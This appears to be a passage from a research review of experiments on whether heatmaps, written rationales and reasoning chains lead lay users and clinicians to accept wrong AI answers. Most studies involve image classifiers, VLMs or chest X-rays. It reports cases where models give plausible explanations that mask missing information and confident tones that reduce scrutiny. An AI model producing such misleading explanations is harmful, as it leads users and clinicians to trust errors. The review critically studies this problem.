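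The faulty maps "did not significantly decrease trust", but people may have discounted them a little. When the classifier was far off, the guesses of people shown random maps stayed 1.0 to 1.4 years further from its prediction than those of people shown no map, although neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The figures for these subsets are also rough, because Chu and colleagues sorted the cases partly by the final guess, which the heatmap could have influenced.

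Participants later rated how reasonable and easy to understand the explanations were. They gave the strong maps 5.37 out of 7 and the random ones 4.71, a high score for maps that showed blobs at the edge of a photograph. Some participants noticed the problem. One said that the system did a poor job of recognising faces but that "the ages sound mostly correct", and so went along with it. The heatmaps may have mattered so little because anyone can estimate a person's age from their face, so participants could judge the prediction directly and ignore the map. Chu and colleagues introduced the classifier to another group, which saw no heatmaps, as a fallible teammate called Pat. That group's average error was 8.0 years, the same as with the strong map.

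### Finding errors with a heatmap

Developers also hope that heatmaps will help people understand an error once they know about it. *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020) tested this with 150 workers from the same website. Each worker saw a photograph with its correct label and was told that an algorithm had misidentified it. The worker then tried to pick the algorithm's wrong label from five options, four of which were random labels from a list of 1,000. Some workers also saw five heatmaps made with three methods, including Grad-CAM.

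In the first experiment, heatmaps lowered workers' accuracy by eight percentage points, from 81% to 73%. The second experiment was stricter because it used the same 200 images with and without heatmaps, and no worker took part in both conditions. Heatmaps lowered accuracy there by ten points, from 73% to 63%.

Users' accuracy fell mainly on two kinds of classifier error. In the second experiment, accuracy fell from 84% to 66% when the classifier had confused two similar-looking things. It fell from 59% to 41% when the classifier had relied on the background, for instance by predicting a shower curtain in a bathroom that had none. When the classifier had used only part of an object or labeled a different object in the scene, users' accuracy rose by three to five points, which could be due to chance.

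The task may partly explain this. Because the other options were random labels, workers could often find the answer by choosing the label that best matched the object, and five heatmaps could have distracted them from doing so. This explains the background errors less well, because a heatmap on the bathroom fittings should have given workers the clue they needed.

All the workers knew that the label was wrong, so the experiment does not test whether explanations make people accept wrong answers, or whether explanations of wrong answers are more convincing. It does suggest that people cannot easily work out from a heatmap what went wrong. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) reports a small benefit from heatmaps in a related task. Its 64 participants studied examples of a network's successes and failures, then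 predicted whether it would recognise a cat or a horse in a new image. They were right 60.7% of the time with heatmaps and 55.1% without. Guessing would give about 50%, so neither group understood the network well.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) came closer to the situation of an ordinary user, who does not know whether the answer is right. It reports 19 studies with 50 people each. Most of the images were of birds, because few people can identify bird species. Participants did not see the species names, so they had to judge from the explanation.

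The studies covered four kinds of explanation. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heatmaps, and BagNet does so by adding up evidence from small patches of the image. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the image to similar-looking patches from training photographs. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and decided whether the prediction was correct. The last column gives discrimination, d′, calculated from the average acceptance rates.

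| Explanation | Images | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.15 |
| BagNet | Birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.50 |
| ProtoPNet | Birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 0.53 |
| ProtoTree | Birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 0.09 |
| Grad-CAM | Varied objects | 70.8% | 55.2% | 0.42 |
| BagNet | Varied objects | 66.0% | 64.4% | 0.04 |

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions in every row, and Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations engender trust even in incorrect predictions. The results do not quite establish this, because the study had no group without explanations. A prediction with no name and no explanation would have given participants nothing to judge. Participants may have accepted most predictions simply because they expected a computer to be right most of the time.

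The table does compare how convincing people found explanations of right and wrong answers. In all six rows, the explanations of right predictions convinced more people. Participants varied so much that the gaps of two to five points in three rows could be chance, but the gaps of 15 to 20 points in the other three are probably real. Kim and colleagues' results are therefore evidence against the idea that wrong answers come with more persuasive explanations, at least for these classifiers. The more serious problem is that the difference was too small to help people much in spotting errors. With Grad-CAM on birds, someone who followed their impression of the heatmap would have accepted two thirds of the errors.

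In a second task, participants saw four possible predictions for one image, each with its own explanation, and tried to pick the correct one. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM heatmaps on bird images, participants succeeded 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues also asked which of the four predictions the classifier had chosen. Participants answered this correctly 53.6% of the time when the classifier was wrong. The heatmaps therefore gave participants information about which label the classifier preferred, but were little help in finding the true label when the classifier was wrong.

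Participants still liked having explanations. They would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as driving. They rated their understanding of the method 3.8 out of 5 after the task and 3.5 after seeing their scores.

None of these three studies shows that explanations raise acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) found a hint of this effect. On average, its participants were fairly confident in right outputs regardless of how much explanation they saw, but their confidence in wrong outputs tended to increase with the amount of explanation. This is weak evidence about lay users, because it was only a tendency and judging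 medical images differs from judging birds or ages.

### When the system adds a written reason

VLMs can explain their answers in sentences, which seem easier to check than a heatmap. *The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such explanations help people find a defect that ought to be obvious. The researchers gave visual question answering systems images with the colour removed, while participants saw the same images in full colour and did not know about the change. The study used only questions that a system answered correctly with colour and incorrectly without it, so the missing colour could account for every error.

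One question asked what season a photograph showed. When the photograph was in colour, a system called NLX-GPT answered "summer". Without colour, it answered "fall" and explained that the trees are green and the grass is dry. It presumably described the trees as green because trees usually are. The explanation hid the system's lack of colour information, because a participant who read it would naturally assume that the system could detect colour.

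The 160 participants, recruited through the website Prolific, were native English speakers with normal colour vision. Half saw only answers, and the other half also saw explanations. Each participant judged 32 items, some of which had colour removed, and rated the system's abilities from 1 to 5. The table gives the ratings for the wrong answers, averaged over four combinations of system and dataset.

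| Rated ability | Answer alone | Answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising colours | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Recognising shapes | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Recognising materials | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Understanding the scene | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Overall competence | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Sieker and colleagues expected explanations to expose the missing colour and to lower the rating for colour recognition, or at least not raise it, but every rating went up. Some of that increase may be reasonable, because the systems could still recognise shapes and an explanation that correctly mentions a cylinder is evidence of this. But no explanation could be good evidence that the systems recognised colour, so the half-point rise in the colour rating was a mistake.

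However, people still noticed that the answers were bad and scored the systems near the bottom of the scale, with or without explanations. They also rated colour slightly below the other abilities even when they saw only answers, perhaps because many wrong answers were obviously about colour. The study shows that explanations raise trust in a system when its answers are wrong. This is similar to making people accept more wrong answers, but not the same. The study also provides little evidence on whether trust rises more for wrong answers than for right ones, since the ratings for right answers were already high in both groups and had less room to rise.

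*Do Language Models Help or Harm?* (Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on acceptance itself. Participants identified dog breeds with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. Each participant completed two conditions, one with a Grad-CAM heatmap and one with a heatmap and a written narrative from GPT-4o, a VLM made by OpenAI. They saw both right and wrong predictions in each condition.

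Participants were more likely to accept incorrect predictions when the narrative was added to the highlight. This supports the claim that explanations raise acceptance of wrong answers, but only for the narrative, because the highlight was present in both conditions. The narrative also raised participants' confidence, especially when the AI was right, but did not improve their overall accuracy. The larger increase in confidence for right answers counts somewhat against the idea that explanations favour errors. Acceptance rates for right and wrong predictions, with and without the narrative, would be needed to settle that.

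The difference in tasks may explain why Naiseh and colleagues got different results from Chu and colleagues. Most people can judge roughly whether a face looks 30 or 50, but few can tell similar dog breeds apart, so participants in the dog task were less able to spot errors in a fluent explanation. The studies also used different types of explanation, and no experiment has separated this effect from that of the task. Doing so would require testing heatmaps and narratives on both an easy task and a hard one, along with a group that saw only answers. Text explanations seem to have had the same effect in tasks without images. Sieker and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which highlighted words made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether or not they were accurate.

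### Flawed reasoning and a confident tone

Those studies used short explanations. Newer VLMs can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives users more to check and more places where an error can go unnoticed. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into such chains and tested whether people noticed them.

Each participant saw an image of an everyday situation with a short description, a chain of reasoning, and a final judgement of whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. GPT-4 wrote the chains for 400 situations. Some had no planted error. Others left out a necessary step (an omission), contradicted themselves, or mentioned something not in the scene (a hallucination). Separately, the final judgement was either right, meaning that it matched most people's view, or wrong. Park and colleagues aimed for 100 participants in each of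 the eight conditions.

Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the final judgement, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements without human review.

| Judgement | Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | No planted error | 4% | 5.86 | 4.45 |
| Right | Omission | 31% | 5.15 | 3.72 |
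| Right | Contradiction | 55% | 4.62 | 3.10 |
| Right | Hallucination | 51% | 4.68 | 3.02 |
| Wrong | No planted error | 27% | 2.54 | 1.97 |
| Wrong | Omission | 48% | 2.81 | 1.98 |
| Wrong | Contradiction | 82% | 2.45 | 1.55 |
| Wrong | Hallucination | 78% | 2.07 | 1.43 |

People found contradictions and hallucinations far more often than omissions. They also reported more errors of every kind when the final judgement was wrong, which Park and colleagues take as a sign that people examine reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. But participants also reported more errors beside a wrong judgement when no error had been planted (27% compared with 4%). Above those baselines, a planted contradiction raised the rate by 51 points beside a right judgement and 55 beside a wrong one, while a planted omission raised it by 27 and 21 points. So people seem to have been about equally sensitive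 to the planted errors in both cases, and more willing to report errors when they disagreed with the conclusion. The extra reports could also be correct, since reasoning that sounds right but reaches a wrong judgement may well contain a bad step that nobody planted.

Reasoning chains with no planted errors did not persuade people to accept wrong judgements. Average agreement with these judgements was 2.54, well below the middle of the scale. Planted errors mainly reduced agreement with correct judgements, by as much as 1.24 points, perhaps because agreement with wrong ones was already low.

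Stated trust correlated strongly with agreement (0.82) and negatively with error detection (−0.45), so people who noticed errors tended to trust the system less. Correlation alone cannot show whether agreeing with the judgement made people careless or whether finding an error made them disagree.

Park and colleagues also rewrote the chains in different tones without changing their content. The confident version added words such as "definitely" and "clearly", and the hedged version used words such as "might" and "perhaps".

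| Judgement | Tone | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Neutral | 38.3% | 5.11 | 3.58 |
| Right | Confident | 31.2% | 4.97 | 3.54 |
| Right | Hedged | 36.4% | 5.16 | 3.60 |
| Wrong | Neutral | 62.3% | 2.52 | 1.78 |
| Wrong | Confident | 52.0% | 2.46 | 1.76 |
| Wrong | Hedged | 61.5% | 2.42 | 1.67 |

People reported fewer errors when the tone was confident, and ten points fewer when the judgement was wrong. Their agreement and trust were very slightly lower than with a neutral tone. Park and colleagues conclude that confident tones "suppress scrutiny and inflate reliance", but their averages support only the claim about scrutiny. A hedged tone had little effect, so telling a VLM to sound less sure may not make its users more careful.

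The experiment had no group that saw judgements without reasoning, so it cannot show whether explanations make people accept more wrong answers. It is closer to a comparison of how convincing the explanations for right and wrong answers are, and participants trusted the system much more when its judgement was right. But it tests the explanations poorly, because the "right" judgement was by definition the popular one, and participants already had moral opinions. They could agree or disagree without reading the reasoning, whereas someone who asks a VLM about an unfamiliar plant usually has no prior opinion to check the answer against.

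Park and colleagues then looked for the same flaws in 1,200 chains from six VLMs. In the three closed models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), the most common flaw was omission, at 36–42%, which was also the flaw people were worst at spotting. Across the six models, words expressing certainty appeared in 23–36% of outputs and hedges in 4–9%. The models date from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4 did the classifying, although two human checkers agreed on 92% of a sample of the error labels. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some omissions may have been harmless because a reader would consider the missing steps too obvious to mention.

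### No direct test of VLM highlights

This evidence includes little on highlights from VLMs. Chu and colleagues and Kim and colleagues studied heatmaps from classifiers, while Sieker and colleagues and Park and colleagues studied VLMs with written explanations. There appears to be no published experiment in which people rate how convincing a VLM's highlights are for right and wrong answers. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* comes closest, and in that study highlights on documents helped participants spot errors.

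The results from classifiers may not carry over to VLMs, because Kim and colleagues hid the species names, whereas a VLM's user reads the answer first and looks at the highlight with that answer in mind. A highlight around a dog could seem to support "terrier" and "spaniel" equally well. But a user who asks what a sign says and gets a box around a tree will know at once that something is wrong. Bad highlights are probably easier to catch when the question is about a small, definite part of the image than when it is about the whole image, but this is an untested guess.

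Other experiments supply parts of what a proper test would need. A skin-disease experiment, described in HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, compared heatmaps and plain-language explanations with a prediction shown alone. An experiment by He and colleagues showed some users a quality score beside each explanation to warn them of bad ones. VLMs tend to go wrong on harder images, but the method of Sieker and colleagues could let researchers compare right and wrong answers about the same image. Removing the colour from the system's input makes it wrongly answer a question that it otherwise answers correctly, while the user sees the same picture and question either way. If researchers added a highlight to each answer, and left it out for a comparison group, they could measure whether people find the highlights on wrong answers more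 or less convincing than those on right answers, and whether either kind changes what people accept.

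## What happens when clinicians see highlighted regions beside wrong advice?

Unlike most of the lay participants, clinicians can look at the highlighted part of a scan and judge whether the disease is there. A badly placed highlight could therefore help them catch the model's error. But a highlight on a real abnormality might also lead them to accept a wrong diagnosis. Researchers have found both effects, in one case within the same experiment.

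### Four versions of the same advice

In most experiments with clinicians, the advice came from an image classifier or from the researchers. Kayser and colleagues used a VLM and also tested advice without explanations, so their experiment is the closest test of the question. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students, mostly from the United Kingdom and Romania, who all had some training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists.

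Each participant judged 80 X-rays in four blocks of 20. The advice named a single finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. One block showed only the advice, and the other three added a heatmap, a written explanation, or both. Kayser and colleagues randomised the order of the blocks. They also told participants that each block used a different AI model, so that a bad impression of one would not affect the next, but the same model gave all the advice. The best fifth of participants earned double pay.

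The advice was wrong for 24 of the 80 X-rays, so each participant saw about six errors per block, and each condition produced about 510 judgements of wrong advice. The wrong advice always named a finding that was absent, so anyone who got such a case wrong had accepted the error. A ten-point fall in accuracy on these cases is therefore a ten-point rise in the false acceptance rate.

| Cases | Comparison | Difference in accuracy (percentage points) |
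|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Written explanation against heatmap | −6.2 |
| Wrong advice | Written explanation against both | −7.3 |
| Wrong advice, largely correct explanation | Written explanation against advice alone | −10.1 |
| Right advice, poor explanation | Written explanation against heatmap | +6.6 |
| Right advice, poor explanation | Written explanation against both | +5.7 |

Averaged over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Written explanations made participants more likely to agree with the advice, with an overall agreement rate of 67.3%, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. This lowered their accuracy when the advice was wrong and raised it somewhat when the advice was right.

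Written explanations with largely correct content raised acceptance of errors by 10.1 points compared with advice alone. Participants did better on wrong advice with heatmaps than with written explanations. Adding a heatmap to the text seems to have offset most of that increase, as participants accepted 7.3 points fewer errors with both than with text alone.

In the X-ray experiment, adding text to a heatmap lowered the false acceptance rate by only about one point. This is hard to reconcile with the dog-breed experiment by Naiseh and colleagues, in which lay users accepted more errors when a narrative was added to the heatmap. The clinicians were better able than the lay users to check the text, and the X-ray model had learned to write it from sentences in real radiology reports.

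A rough calculation suggests that written explanations also raised acceptance of wrong advice more than acceptance of right advice. If total accuracy was the same with text alone as with both explanations, a gain of 7.3 × 30/70, or about 3.1 points, on the 70% of cases with right advice would balance the 7.3-point loss on the 30% with wrong advice. Acceptance would then have risen by more than twice as many percentage points for wrong advice as for right advice. But the experiment found no significant difference in total accuracy, which does not show that the two were equal, and the calculation compares text with text and heatmap, not with advice alone.

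Some of the effects lost significance when Kayser and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. Before that correction, most of the differences in the table were significant only at the 5% level, so their exact size deserves little weight.

### When a correct explanation supports a wrong answer

To score an explanation of wrong advice, the three radiologists judged how well it pointed to findings that would be relevant to the suggested disease. A heatmap over a real shadow in the lung could therefore score highly for pneumonia even when the patient did not have it. Kayser and colleagues called an explanation correct if its score was in the upper half, so the label is relative. They illustrated each of their four categories with one X-ray:

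| Category | Advice | Explanation | Suggested finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing | Wrong | Poor | Atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung) | Participants spotted the error more often than with advice alone |
| Misleading | Wrong | Largely correct | Alveolar haemorrhage | Participants accepted the error more often than with advice alone |
| Confusing | Right | Poor | Aspiration (inhaled food or fluid) | Participants rejected the right advice more often than with advice alone |
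| Convincing | Right | Largely correct | Pneumonia | Participants were very accurate, especially with the written explanation |

These are hand-picked examples. The evidence for a general pattern comes from a statistical model fitted to all the judgements. In slightly simplified notation, the model is

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + βₐA + βₜ + βₜₐA + βₜₑE + βₜₑₐEA + u + v

where p is the probability that a participant judges an X-ray correctly, A is 1 for right advice and 0 for wrong, and E is the radiologists' score for the explanation. Coefficients with a t have a separate value for each type of explanation, while u and v allow for the skill of the participant and the difficulty of the X-ray. With wrong advice, A is 0, and one extra point of explanation correctness changes the log-odds of a correct judgement by βₜₑ. With right advice, it changes them by βₜₑ + βₜₑₐ. The model can therefore find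 that correct explanations help in one case and hurt in the other.

Kayser and colleagues found that as explanations became more correct, clinicians did better when the advice was right and worse when it was wrong. The pattern was stronger for heatmaps, with or without text, than for text alone. Clinicians who saw a heatmap apparently looked at what it marked and adjusted their answer, whereas a written explanation made them more willing to agree with the advice, even when radiologists thought the explanation was poor.

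Heatmaps can look harmless on average and still do harm when the explanation is correct but the advice is wrong, or the reverse. Kayser and colleagues report that in these mismatched cases heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points and heatmaps with text by 3.9 points, though the second result just missed significance. They add that people would have been better off with no explanation. Because these figures combine both kinds of mismatch, they do not show how much heatmaps raised acceptance of wrong advice. The baseline is also unclear, because the paper gives the gain from heatmaps with text in matched cases as 4.3 points in one passage and as 6.3 points over advice alone in another.

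When the explanation and advice were both right or both wrong, showing text and a heatmap together gave the highest accuracy. The model predicts 76.5% accuracy in these cases with text alone, and the reported differences imply about 77% with advice alone, 79% with a heatmap and 84% with text and a heatmap. The advantage of the combination remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

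Whether heatmaps would help in a hospital depends on how often wrong advice comes with a poor heatmap. In the study by Kayser and colleagues, wrong advice generally came with less correct explanations, which favours heatmaps. But they chose their 80 X-rays from 160 so that all levels of explanation correctness were about equally common. That was sensible for measuring the effect of correctness, but a hospital would have a different mix of revealing and misleading heatmaps, so the overall result might differ.

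Participants' preferences did not match what helped them. Of the four conditions, they ranked written explanations first, with an average rank of 1.85, followed by written explanations with heatmaps (2.05), no explanation, and heatmaps alone (3.11). Yet when participants correctly rejected wrong advice, they rated less correct heatmaps as more useful, which suggests that they had used the bad heatmap as a clue. When they wrongly accepted advice, they tended to rate correct explanations as more useful, so they found explanations helpful even when those explanations misled them.

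The correctness of the explanation made no significant difference to how long participants spent on each X-ray. They took 36.0 seconds per X-ray with advice alone, 39.6 with a heatmap, 42.8 with a text explanation and 43.1 with both.

### A box on the image or a similar case

Explanations can also point to evidence without a heatmap. In 2022, 220 physicians in the United States took part in a randomised online experiment with a fictional AI assistant called ChestAId. Radiologists had prepared both its advice and its explanations. The participants were 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, and most of the 220 were still in training.

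Each physician read eight chest X-rays. They first opened the image and a note on the patient's history, and then saw ChestAId's advice, which they could accept, change or reject. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. About half the physicians saw boxes on the X-ray marking the supposed evidence. The others saw a typical example of the suggested disease beside the X-ray, with text saying that the AI had found the two images similar.

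| | Boxes | Similar image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Each X-ray appeared with right advice for some physicians and wrong advice for others, so differences between the images cannot explain the gap between the first two rows. Across both groups, physicians diagnosed the same eight X-rays correctly 89% of the time with right advice and 25% with wrong advice. No physician made a diagnosis without advice, so the experiment cannot show how much of this gap came from right advice helping and how much from wrong advice hurting. A physician could also change or reject wrong advice and still get the diagnosis wrong, so the false acceptance rate was not necessarily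 75%.

When the advice was right, physicians clearly diagnosed more accurately with boxes than with similar images. When it was wrong, they were slightly less accurate with boxes (45 correct diagnoses out of 191) than with similar images (62 out of 238), but the 2.5-point difference could easily be due to chance. A rough 95% interval, which ignores that each physician judged more than one case, runs from 11 points worse with boxes to 6 points better.

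The effect of boxes wasn't consistent across individual X-rays either. Physicians given wrong advice did worse with boxes than with a similar image on four of the eight X-rays, and better on the other four. When ChestAId suggested pneumonia on a normal X-ray, 21% got the diagnosis right with boxes and 39% with a similar image. When it mistook a rib fracture for a nodule, 22% got it right with boxes and 6.5% with a similar image. Only 19 to 39 physicians saw each of these combinations of X-ray and explanation.

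The researchers nonetheless warned that boxes might encourage overreliance, because boxes raised a measure they called "simple trust" by about the same amount whether the advice was right or wrong. Simple trust is how far a physician's final diagnosis agreed with the advice, divided by the number of seconds the physician took. Roughly, a physician who fully accepted the advice after 10 seconds would score 100 ÷ 10 = 10, and one who did so after 20 seconds would score 5. Quick rejection gives a large negative score.

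Simple trust can rise without any increase in errors, because a group that accepts wrong advice as often as another group but four seconds sooner scores higher. Accuracy on wrong advice hardly differed, so the experiment shows that physicians with boxes followed errors faster but doesn't show that they followed more of them. The saved time might still matter if a physician would have used it to look again, but those who saw similar images took that extra time and were wrong about as often.

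Physicians did not seem to notice the effect of the explanations. The two groups did not differ significantly in how useful they found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses. When the advice was correct, boxes helped radiologists only if ChestAId's stated confidence was low, and helped the other physicians only if it was high.

The experiment compared two explanations and found little difference between them when the advice was wrong. It had no group that saw advice without an explanation, so it cannot show whether boxes raise acceptance of errors.

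### Can a heatmap expose a biased model?

Jabbour and colleagues included that missing comparison in a trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants chest X-rays and short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI advice came from models with a deliberate bias, such as a tendency to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians saw only the models' predictions, and the other half also saw heatmaps. A heatmap could have revealed the bias by marking something irrelevant to the disease.

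Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed with each kind of advice.

| Advice | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy much more than ordinary predictions raised it, and heatmaps barely changed this. With biased advice, accuracy was 2.3 percentage points higher with heatmaps than without (95% interval from 2.7 points lower to 7.2 points higher). The trial therefore provides no evidence that heatmaps make clinicians more likely to accept errors, and the interval rules out a large increase. The trial also provides little evidence that heatmaps help clinicians recognise a biased model.

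Kayser and colleagues also found that their heatmaps had little effect on average, although the heatmaps helped in some cases and did harm in others.

### Half as many errors with heatmaps

Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues reported a much larger benefit in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*. Six breast radiologists read the same 200 mammograms three times: unaided, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a Grad-CAM heatmap. The advice placed each mammogram in a category similar to those of BI-RADS, the scale radiologists use to grade how suspicious a breast image looks.

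According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, the researchers secretly moved 30% of the recommendations by one category, making them wrong but still plausible. In half of these cases, radiologists saw the advice before deciding, and the researchers counted following it as automation bias. In the other half, radiologists decided first, and the researchers counted cases in which they abandoned a correct first impression for the wrong recommendation.

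| Altered cases | Advice alone | Advice with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown first, all radiologists | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Advice shown after a first decision, all radiologists | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |
| Advice shown first, least experienced radiologists | 41.7% | 20.0% |

Heatmaps appear to have halved the number of incorrect suggestions that radiologists followed. AuntMinnieEurope reports that radiologists still followed about one in five, but the counts add up to 63 of 360, slightly more than one in six. If the result is sound, it contradicts the claim that explanations raise acceptance of wrong answers, at least for these radiologists and heatmaps.

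However, the order of the three rounds could explain much of the fall. The radiologists saw the heatmaps in the last round, after they had read every mammogram twice and spent one round with a system whose advice was altered in nearly a third of cases. Nobody told them about the alterations, but an experienced reader might well notice that the AI's advice often didn't match the mammograms, and become more careful. The gap of at least a month between sessions makes it harder to remember a particular mammogram, but it does less to change a low opinion of the AI.

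There is some evidence that the radiologists still took the AI's advice into account, since their accuracy on the unaltered cases rose from 86.2% unaided to 90.1% with advice and heatmaps. But a third look at the same images could also have improved their accuracy. Showing the heatmaps to half of the radiologists in the second round would have distinguished between the two explanations.

Another problem is that the researchers created the errors by altering the AI's recommendations. Grad-CAM calculates a heatmap from the model's own output, so unless the researchers also recalculated the heatmaps to match, radiologists saw wrong advice beside a heatmap for the original advice. For example, a mammogram that the AI had rated as suspicious might have appeared with a bright spot on its heatmap and a recommendation indicating less suspicion. That mismatch would help radiologists catch the error,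 but it would be absent when a model makes a real mistake, because the heatmap would be calculated from the mistaken output.

The study's adjusted model also gives a smaller effect than the raw counts. For cases with the advice shown first, the counts give an odds ratio of (32/148) ÷ (65/115), or about 0.38, while the adjusted model gives 0.56. Starting from 36%, the adjusted ratio would mean a fall to about 24%, rather than the 18% in the raw counts. A radiologist might also sometimes make the same one-category error alone, so the AI may not have caused every case in the first row.

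The study took place at a single centre, and half of the mammograms showed cancer, far more than in ordinary screening. Each experience group had only two radiologists, so the fall from 41.7% to 20.0% among the least experienced is based on two people. The researchers present the work as a controlled demonstration, not as an estimate of how often such errors happen in practice.

Heatmaps also can't be expected to help in the same way when a model overlooks a disease, because there is no finding to highlight. All the errors in the X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues were false alarms. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes an experiment with 60 mammograms, including 14 cases in which the AI missed something and 14 false alarms. When the AI had missed the cancer, readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, dropped from 71% to 39%, according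 to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Wrong advice can therefore draw a clinician's eyes away from the evidence, when a highlight is supposed to draw them to it.

### When radiographers disagree with the heatmap

Most of these experiments measured what clinicians decided. *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2024) also measured how far clinicians agreed with the heatmaps. Twelve reporting radiographers in the UK, who take X-rays and have additional training in writing diagnoses, each examined 18 sets of X-rays of arms, shoulders or hands. They first gave their own opinion, then saw Grad-CAM heatmaps from a classifier, and finally saw the classifier's verdict of normal or abnormal.

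In the 144 cases where the radiographers had found an abnormality, they judged that the heatmap matched it fully in 22.2%, partly in 31.9% and not at all in 45.8%. Yet their majority opinion matched the classifier's prediction on 26 of the 30 sets of X-rays. They therefore often agreed with the classifier's prediction but not with its heatmap, much as in the "confusing" cases in the chest X-ray experiment.

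The more radiographers agreed with a heatmap, the higher they rated their trust in the AI (rank correlation of magnitude 0.58). Trust was more weakly correlated with agreement with the AI's verdict (0.37). Radiographers may therefore trust a system too little when its heatmaps are poor, even if its answers are right, and too much when its heatmaps are well placed.

But the radiographers' trust in the AI had almost no correlation (about −0.01) with how willing they said they were to change their diagnosis. In 179 of 216 responses, they said the AI had not changed their mind. In 35 they said it might have, and in only 2 that it had. They had already committed to an answer and may have been reluctant to admit being swayed. They also mostly agreed with the classifier, so they had few reasons to switch.

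The study provides little evidence about wrong advice in particular. No independent diagnosis was available, so Rainey and colleagues took the majority opinion of the participants as the truth. A classifier error that misled most of the radiographers would therefore have counted as a correct answer. By this standard the classifier made four mistakes, three of them false alarms. For one of these false alarms, all seven radiographers who saw the case rejected the classifier's prediction.

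A larger experiment avoided this problem. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers using 21 X-ray cases. At least three experts had already written reports on each case. The classifier had performed well on its laboratory test images but got only 12 of the 21 cases right (57.1%). Each participant judged three cases, first unaided, then with heatmaps, and then with the classifier's verdict and stated confidence.

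The AI's feedback made participants more accurate overall, but not when the AI was wrong or when students looked at X-rays with an abnormality. Participants' stated trust in the AI fell during the experiment, which was reasonable because the AI was wrong almost half of the time. Everyone saw the heatmap before the AI's diagnosis, so the lack of benefit on wrong cases does not show what a heatmap adds when a clinician has already seen the AI's wrong diagnosis, or opens a scan with both already on it.

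### What produced the advice and the highlights

Although all of these experiments concern AI advice on medical images, the advice and the highlights came from very different places.

| Experiment | Source of the advice | Source of the highlight | Comparison with advice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kayser and colleagues | VLM | Grad-CAM | Yes, in random order |
| ChestAId | Radiologists | Boxes by radiologists | No |
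| Jabbour and colleagues | AI models, some biased on purpose | Heatmaps | Yes, between groups |
| Pesapane and colleagues | AI model, with 30% of its advice altered | Grad-CAM | Yes, but in an earlier round |
| Rainey and colleagues, both studies | Classifier | Grad-CAM | No |

Only the X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues used a VLM, but its heatmap came from the model's image classifier, so it related to the model's choice of finding rather than its written explanation. None of these experiments showed clinicians the attention maps that audits of MedGemma and Qwen3-VL found to be nearly unrelated to what affected the model's answers. Clinicians might recognize that such maps are unreliable because many would highlight irrelevant tissue, but they might also be misled when a map happened to highlight a real finding.

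Highlights made by people have the opposite weakness, because an expert who has to illustrate a wrong diagnosis will look for the most believable place to mark, while a real model may mark the edge of the film. Radiologists made ChestAId's boxes to resemble a good AI system's output, and a senior radiologist drew the heatmaps for *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a mammography pilot study. Experiments with human-made highlights can test how clinicians react to a well-placed highlight beside a wrong answer, but cannot show how often a model would produce one.

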